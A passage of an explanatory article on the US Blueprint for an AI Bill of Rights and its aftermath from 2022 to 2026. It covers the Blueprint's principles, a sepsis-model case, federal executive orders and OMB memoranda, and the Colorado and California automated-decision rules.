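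On data privacy, OSTP rejected the usual practice of having people click through terms of service. It said companies should collect only the data they strictly need, delete it on a schedule and ask for consent to one specific use at a time. If someone withdraws consent, the company should remove their data from systems built with it, which can be hard once a model has learned from the data. OSTP also said employers and public schools should not monitor people continuously. It called for stricter rules for sensitive data, which includes all data about children and information about health, work, education, criminal justice and personal finance. Companies should not sell sensitive data, and any use of it that could limit someone's rights or opportunities should go through an ethics review.

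The principle of notice and explanation addresses cases like that of an older person with disabilities who lost home care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Their lawyer could not find out why until a witness revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. OSTP wanted people to know that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and how it reached its result. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, it said organisations should use only "fully transparent models", whose behaviour they can explain in advance. This seems to rule out the large neural networks behind most of today's prominent AI systems.

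Finally, people should be able to opt out in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to reach a person who can correct a mistake. That person's decision has to take effect throughout the system and undo the earlier harm. OSTP described a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her records with her dog's. She found the error, but her doctors were afraid to override the software. In sensitive fields, a human should consider the case before any system intervenes directly in a high-risk matter such as sentencing or medical care.

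Several of these protections already existed in some places. Idaho requires proof that tools for assessing defendants before trial are free of bias, and makes the records behind them public. At least 24 states let voters fix a ballot after signature-matching software wrongly rejects it. Venkatasubramanian said the team had included such examples to show that its expectations were realistic.

### A sepsis model, step by step

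One of the Blueprint's examples is a proprietary model that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent study published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and produced so many false alarms that it caused "alert fatigue", in which staff stop paying attention to warnings.

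The model is clearly in scope, whether or not anyone calls it AI, because it uses computation to aid decisions that affect health care, a critical service. OSTP's list of examples includes predictive models that support clinical decisions.

OSTP used the case to illustrate the Blueprint's principle of safe and effective systems. Under the Blueprint, each hospital would have tested the model on its own patients, because a model that works at one hospital may not work at another. It would also have compared the alerts with how well doctors and nurses spotted sepsis without them. The hospital would have monitored both the model and how staff responded to it, so it should have noticed if they had begun to ignore the alerts. Outside researchers would have had access to the model early on, whereas Wong and colleagues tested it when it was already in wide use.

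The other four principles would have added more work:

- **Discrimination:** OSTP reported no evidence that the model was biased. The developer and the hospitals would still have had to compare its error rates across groups. If doctors had missed sepsis more often in some groups, for instance, a model that learned from their diagnoses might do the same.
- **Privacy:** Medical records are sensitive data. The company could have trained the model on them only if that was legal and in line with what patients expected, and it could not have sold them.
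- **Notice and explanation:** Patients would have known that the hospital was using the model, and doctors would have seen why it raised an alert. Because the stakes are high, the model itself would probably have had to be fully transparent, which is difficult for a company that wants to keep its method secret. OSTP suggested limited waivers of trade secrecy for such cases.
- **Human alternatives:** An alert could have summoned a clinician but not started treatment by itself. Staff would have needed training in when to overrule it, and someone would have had to be available immediately. A patient might have been able to opt out, depending on what counts as appropriate in a busy ward.

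A hospital that did none of this would not have broken any rule in the Blueprint, because the Blueprint has no binding rules.

### The legal disclaimer

On the second page, OSTP stated that the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change or interpret any law, and nobody can use it to sue the government. A company that follows it may still be breaking the law. OSTP added that some fields, such as automated health diagnosis, would probably need their own guidance.

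Existing law already required some of the protections. Civil rights law, for example, prohibits many kinds of discrimination, and lenders have to explain certain credit decisions. OSTP acknowledged that some of the others would require new laws or policies.

The widest exception is for the police, the military and the intelligence agencies. Lander and Nelson had named wrongful arrests among the harms of AI, and OSTP lists predictive policing and real-time facial recognition among the systems the Blueprint covers. But under the disclaimer, the Blueprint does not limit the lawful activities of government agencies. The disclaimer also allows the police to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods, and it leaves defence and intelligence work to those agencies' own AI principles. The Blueprint therefore adds no constraints on any of them beyond those already imposed by courts and existing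 privacy rules.

### From bill of rights to blueprint

OSTP kept all four rights that Lander and Nelson had suggested, and extended most of them. It did not make any of their enforcement ideas a requirement.

| Subject | WIRED article, October 2021 | Blueprint, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing about automated decisions | When and how AI influences decisions on civil rights and liberties | Notice and explanation, also for decisions on jobs, credit, health care and benefits |
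| Audits | No use of AI without a careful audit | Testing before and after launch, with independent evaluation |
| Surveillance | Freedom from pervasive or discriminatory monitoring | Limits on monitoring, but none on lawful police or intelligence work |
| Recourse | "Meaningful recourse" for harm | A person who can correct the decision, but no enforceable right |
| Personal data | Not a separate right | A full principle |
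| Opting out | Not mentioned | Possible "where appropriate" |
| Federal purchasing and contractors | Possible requirement to respect the rights | No requirement |
| New laws | Possible, to fill gaps | Necessary for some protections, but no position on any bill |

In *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, described the word "blueprint" as a step back from what the White House had originally called for.

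Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that OSTP does not make laws or regulations, and that its staff could not even talk to regulators without lawyers present. He said the document was never meant to be a set of rules, and that if the team had tried for a law, "this might never have happened". His account is consistent with the WIRED article, in which Lander and Nelson promised only to develop the bill of rights and left its enforcement open. The Regulatory Review had pointed out in January 2022 that it was unclear whether the text would bind anyone.

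OSTP lacked the power to issue binding rules itself, but Biden or OMB could have told agencies what to buy without waiting for Congress. Neither issued such an instruction with the Blueprint, and Venkatasubramanian did not explain why. He said there had been a few discussions about the title but did not say who had proposed "blueprint". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who joined him in the interview, thought that promising a bill of rights and then publishing a large advisory document was probably a communications error.

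In the post announcing the Blueprint, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer left it to others to apply the principles. Policymakers could write them into law, product managers could use them as a checklist, and parents could use them to question their children's schools.

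## What the AI Bill of Rights changed, October 2022 to 2026

The Blueprint could have an effect only if people with more power than OSTP adopted it. President Joe Biden did so for federal agencies in 2023, and President Donald Trump undid part of that work in 2025. Colorado and California have since written similar protections into binding rules for private organisations, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

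### Too weak for some, too broad for others

WIRED, which had published Lander and Nelson's article a year earlier, called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech", according to WRAL TechWire. The magazine argued that the Blueprint had no power over the companies that do most to shape AI, and that it would matter only if it changed what federal agencies bought or helped parents, workers and designers ask harder questions.

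Administration officials expected enforcement to come sector by sector, according to Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field*. The health department would deal with AI in health care, for example, and the housing department with discrimination in housing prices.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a panel on the Blueprint in December 2022. Some panellists agreed that health, housing and education need different rules, and thought the European Union was struggling because it was trying to cover everything in one law. But Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s blueprint* questioned whether companies would regulate themselves when they profit from keeping their systems opaque, and concluded that legislation might be the only way to make the rights enforceable. It counted at least a dozen agencies with "some sort of binding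 guidance" on automated systems. This overstated the guidance's force, since the two examples it gave, the Federal Trade Commission's advice to businesses and the Food and Drug Administration's principles for medical devices, were advisory.

The sector-by-sector plan was also weak where state and local governments choose the software. The Associated Press had found that a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory neglect investigations in its first years. OSTP staff contacted people quoted in the story to learn more, but the Blueprint gave the federal government no way to influence counties like Allegheny. A senior official told reporters only that the administration was looking at how to align federal grants with its AI guidance.

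Brookings thought the exemption for law enforcement was perhaps the Blueprint's greatest limitation, because it extended even to federal bodies such as airport security and customs. In its disclaimer, OSTP had cited existing safeguards, including a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI. But that order applies only to federal agencies, and local police made most of the wrongful arrests that had made facial recognition notorious.

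Business groups had the opposite complaint. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce said the definition of an automated system was so broad that "basic computing" could face the same oversight as complex decision systems. He warned that turning the recommendations into rules could "handcuff America's ability to compete". He preferred the voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was preparing.

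Crenshaw's objection leaves out the Blueprint's condition that a system must be able to affect people meaningfully, which a spreadsheet for planning school lunches would not meet. But the Blueprint set no threshold for such effects, so a cautious company could reasonably have worried about which systems it covered.

### The dispute over NIST's framework

On 19 January 2023, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Frank Lucas and James Comer, wrote to Prabhakar about the Blueprint and NIST's framework, according to ExecutiveGov. FedScoop reported that they complained of "conflicting messages about U.S. federal AI policy". Congress had ordered the framework, which NIST had been developing openly since July 2021. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*, Lucas and Comer thought the Blueprint contradicted the framework on "fundamental issues like defining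 AI" and on what makes a system trustworthy. They asked whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST.

Prabhakar replied that both documents had "critical roles" and that OSTP and NIST worked closely together. She also pointed out similarities between the documents, according to FedScoop. For instance, both proposed giving outside evaluators meaningful access to a system while protecting the developer's intellectual property.

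The Blueprint and NIST's framework differ in scope, but they do not offer competing definitions of AI, because OSTP deliberately avoided defining it. NIST's framework gives an organisation a process for finding and managing its own risks, while the Blueprint lists what the people affected should be able to expect. Both were voluntary, and a company could follow both. The Commerce Department cited them together in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (April 2023).

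Lucas was not persuaded, and in his October 2023 *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* he complained that the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on NIST's work. Later that month, Biden signed an executive order that drew on both the AI Bill of Rights and NIST's work.

### Five promises from the launch

On the day OSTP published the Blueprint, it also announced many agency actions in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*. Some were already under way. The health department had already proposed its rule on clinical algorithms, and guidance on hiring software and disability dated from May. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the Blueprint caused, but it shows what the sector-by-sector plan produced.

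| Promise in October 2022 | What agencies issued | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on tenant-screening algorithms that may violate the Fair Housing Act | Housing department guidance, April 2024 | The department withdrew it in September 2025 |
| A rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions | Health department final rule, April 2024 | The duty to look for and reduce such discrimination took effect in May 2025 |
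| A nondiscrimination standard for models that estimate home values | Joint final rule by six agencies, summer 2024 | The rule took effect in October 2025 |
| Recommendations on AI in teaching, by early 2023 | Education Department report, May 2023 | It was never binding, and the department issued new guidance with different priorities in July 2025 |
| New policies for buying and using AI in government | OMB memoranda, March and autumn 2024 | OMB replaced both in April 2025 |

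The agencies delivered on all five, though often late. The two regulations held up better than the rest when the presidency changed hands. Both rest on statutes, the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reform. To repeal a regulation, an agency has to propose the change, take comments and defend its reasons in court, whereas it can withdraw guidance with a notice.

Lenders now have to guard against discrimination in the software that values homes. The Fair Housing Act still prohibits discrimination against tenants, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development no longer offers guidance on how the act applies to tenant-screening software.

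### Biden's order and the 2024 memorandum

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave parts of the Blueprint legal force inside the government. It told OMB to require minimum safeguards wherever agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety. The order named six practices and attributed them to the Blueprint and NIST's framework together:

- consulting the public;
- checking the quality of data;
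- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- telling people that AI is in use;
- monitoring systems after launch;
- giving people human consideration and a remedy when a decision goes against them.

OMB turned these into detailed instructions in March 2024. Agencies had to test a system in realistic conditions, have it evaluated by someone who had not built it, and write an assessment of its likely effects. They also had to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it got an extension or a waiver. Nelson, who had by then joined the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, praised OMB's guidance.

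OMB went further than OSTP on law enforcement. It presumed that facial recognition, crime forecasting and other police uses affected people's rights, so federal law enforcement agencies had to follow the safeguards too. That answered part of Brookings' criticism, although intelligence agencies and national security systems stayed exempt and OMB had no authority over local police.

In other respects OMB asked for less than the Blueprint. It used a legal definition of AI and left out software that only follows rules written by people, which the Blueprint would have covered. OMB also allowed evaluators to come from another office in the same agency, while OSTP had wanted researchers and journalists to have access as well.

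### What Trump revoked and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told OMB to revise its memoranda. He did not have to revoke the Blueprint, because it had never been government policy. The Blueprint is now on the archived copy of Biden's White House website.

OMB's replacement, issued on 3 April 2025, kept several requirements despite the change of administration. Agencies still have to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and make sure people can intervene. They also have to seek feedback from users and the public, and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. OMB gave them a year to comply.

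The new list has no separate requirement to look for algorithmic discrimination, to notify people harmed by a decision, or to offer an opt-out. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right of appeal, because someone who does not know that software influenced a decision has less reason to challenge it.

The 2024 safeguards were fully in force for only four months, from the December deadline to their replacement in April, which is too short to tell whether they made federal systems fairer.

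### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closest to writing the Blueprint's central term, "algorithmic discrimination", into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined it as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" resulting from the use of an AI system. The similar wording suggests that Colorado borrowed from the Blueprint, but it replaced OSTP's "unjustified" with "unlawful". The definition therefore covered only what discrimination law already prohibited, though the act added duties to prevent such discrimination.

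Colorado's AI act never took effect. Legislators had postponed it to 30 June 2026, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the act (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

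The new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on notice, explanation and human review. Its scope, however, is closer to the Blueprint's than the 2024 act's was. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses computation to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, whether or not anyone calls it AI. OSTP's wording was "make or aid decisions". Both texts exclude web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching and data storage. Technology laws often contain such lists, so the overlap does not prove that legislators copied the Blueprint, but OSTP's approach of regulating decisions instead of defining AI did become law in Colorado.

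### A rejected tenant in Colorado and California

Suppose screening software gives a woman in Denver a low score and a landlord refuses to rent her a flat. From January 2027, the landlord must display a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must also explain in plain language what part the software played. If the software used an eviction record that belongs to someone else, she can have the record corrected, but she has no right to have the score changed. She can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the software.

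She will not be able to opt out beforehand, which the Blueprint would have allowed where appropriate. The act also gives her no new right to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the landlord will get 60 days to fix any violation the attorney general considers fixable.

California's rules, made under its consumer privacy law, are stronger in some ways and much narrower in others. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. A California landlord would generally have to offer either an opt-out in advance or an appeal to a person afterwards. But the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment. They would not apply if an employee who understood the software's score weighed it with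 other evidence and had the authority to decide. Colorado's act has no size threshold and covers nonprofits too. It also covers insurance and essential public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

Crenshaw, who criticised the Blueprint for the Chamber in 2022, is now contesting the details of Colorado's draft rules. The state's Department of Law published them in October 2026 and said that it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise was not binding. He asked for a grace period or at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. Critics who wanted stricter rules had made a similar objection to the Blueprint four years earlier.

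### How well the Blueprint fits general-purpose AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks after OSTP published the Blueprint. The Blueprint does not mention language models, generative AI or general-purpose models. The only chatbots it discusses are customer service tools that pass difficult cases to staff, which OSTP presented as a success. But OSTP did anticipate one harm of generative AI. The Blueprint's examples include apps that create fake nude images of real people, mostly women, without their consent.

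The omission matters less than it may seem because the AI Bill of Rights covers systems that "may not yet exist". It clearly covers an employer who uses a language model to rank job applicants. The breadth that Crenshaw disliked kept the text from going out of date within two months.

Several recommendations in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also suit today's models. The Blueprint calls for both people and software to be used in testing before deployment, and for developers to look for risks from deliberate misuse. It says independent evaluators should get "genuine, unfiltered access to the full system" in time to examine the version that is ready for release. It also says developers should track data generated by earlier models, since errors can build up when a new system learns from it.

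Other demands, such as testing in realistic conditions, assume a system with a single use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, while a small company that builds on the model may be unable to examine its inner workings. OSTP addressed designers, developers and deployers together without saying who should do what. It also asked for a documented reason for using each data source, which is hard to provide for a model trained on a large part of the web.

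Colorado's new act addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to tell their customers about intended uses, training data and known limitations, and requiring those customers to deal with the people affected. The act doesn't cover general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A separate Colorado law covers conversational AI.

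The Blueprint offers much less on large-scale dangers. It says that systems should not endanger people or their communities, and it lists electrical grid controls among its examples, but it does not discuss AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks by itself or escapes human control. The tests it recommends come before deployment, so it barely addresses models that are dangerous while still inside the developer's laboratory. It also leaves the launch decision to the organisation that built or bought the system. Outsiders can report what they find, but no public authority has to approve the launch.

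Biden addressed some of these dangers separately in Executive Order 14110. He used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

In her later work, Nelson tries to connect the two sets of concerns. In a 2023 lecture to researchers who study fairness in computing, she called for "thick alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Nelson adapted "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used "thick description" for accounts that explain the social meaning of what people do. On this view, developers cannot align a model by technical means alone, because its effects depend on which institutions use it and whose values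 it serves. The Blueprint's demand that developers consult affected communities early follows from the same idea. That demand is harder to apply to a model with hundreds of millions of users in many countries, who will often want different things from it.
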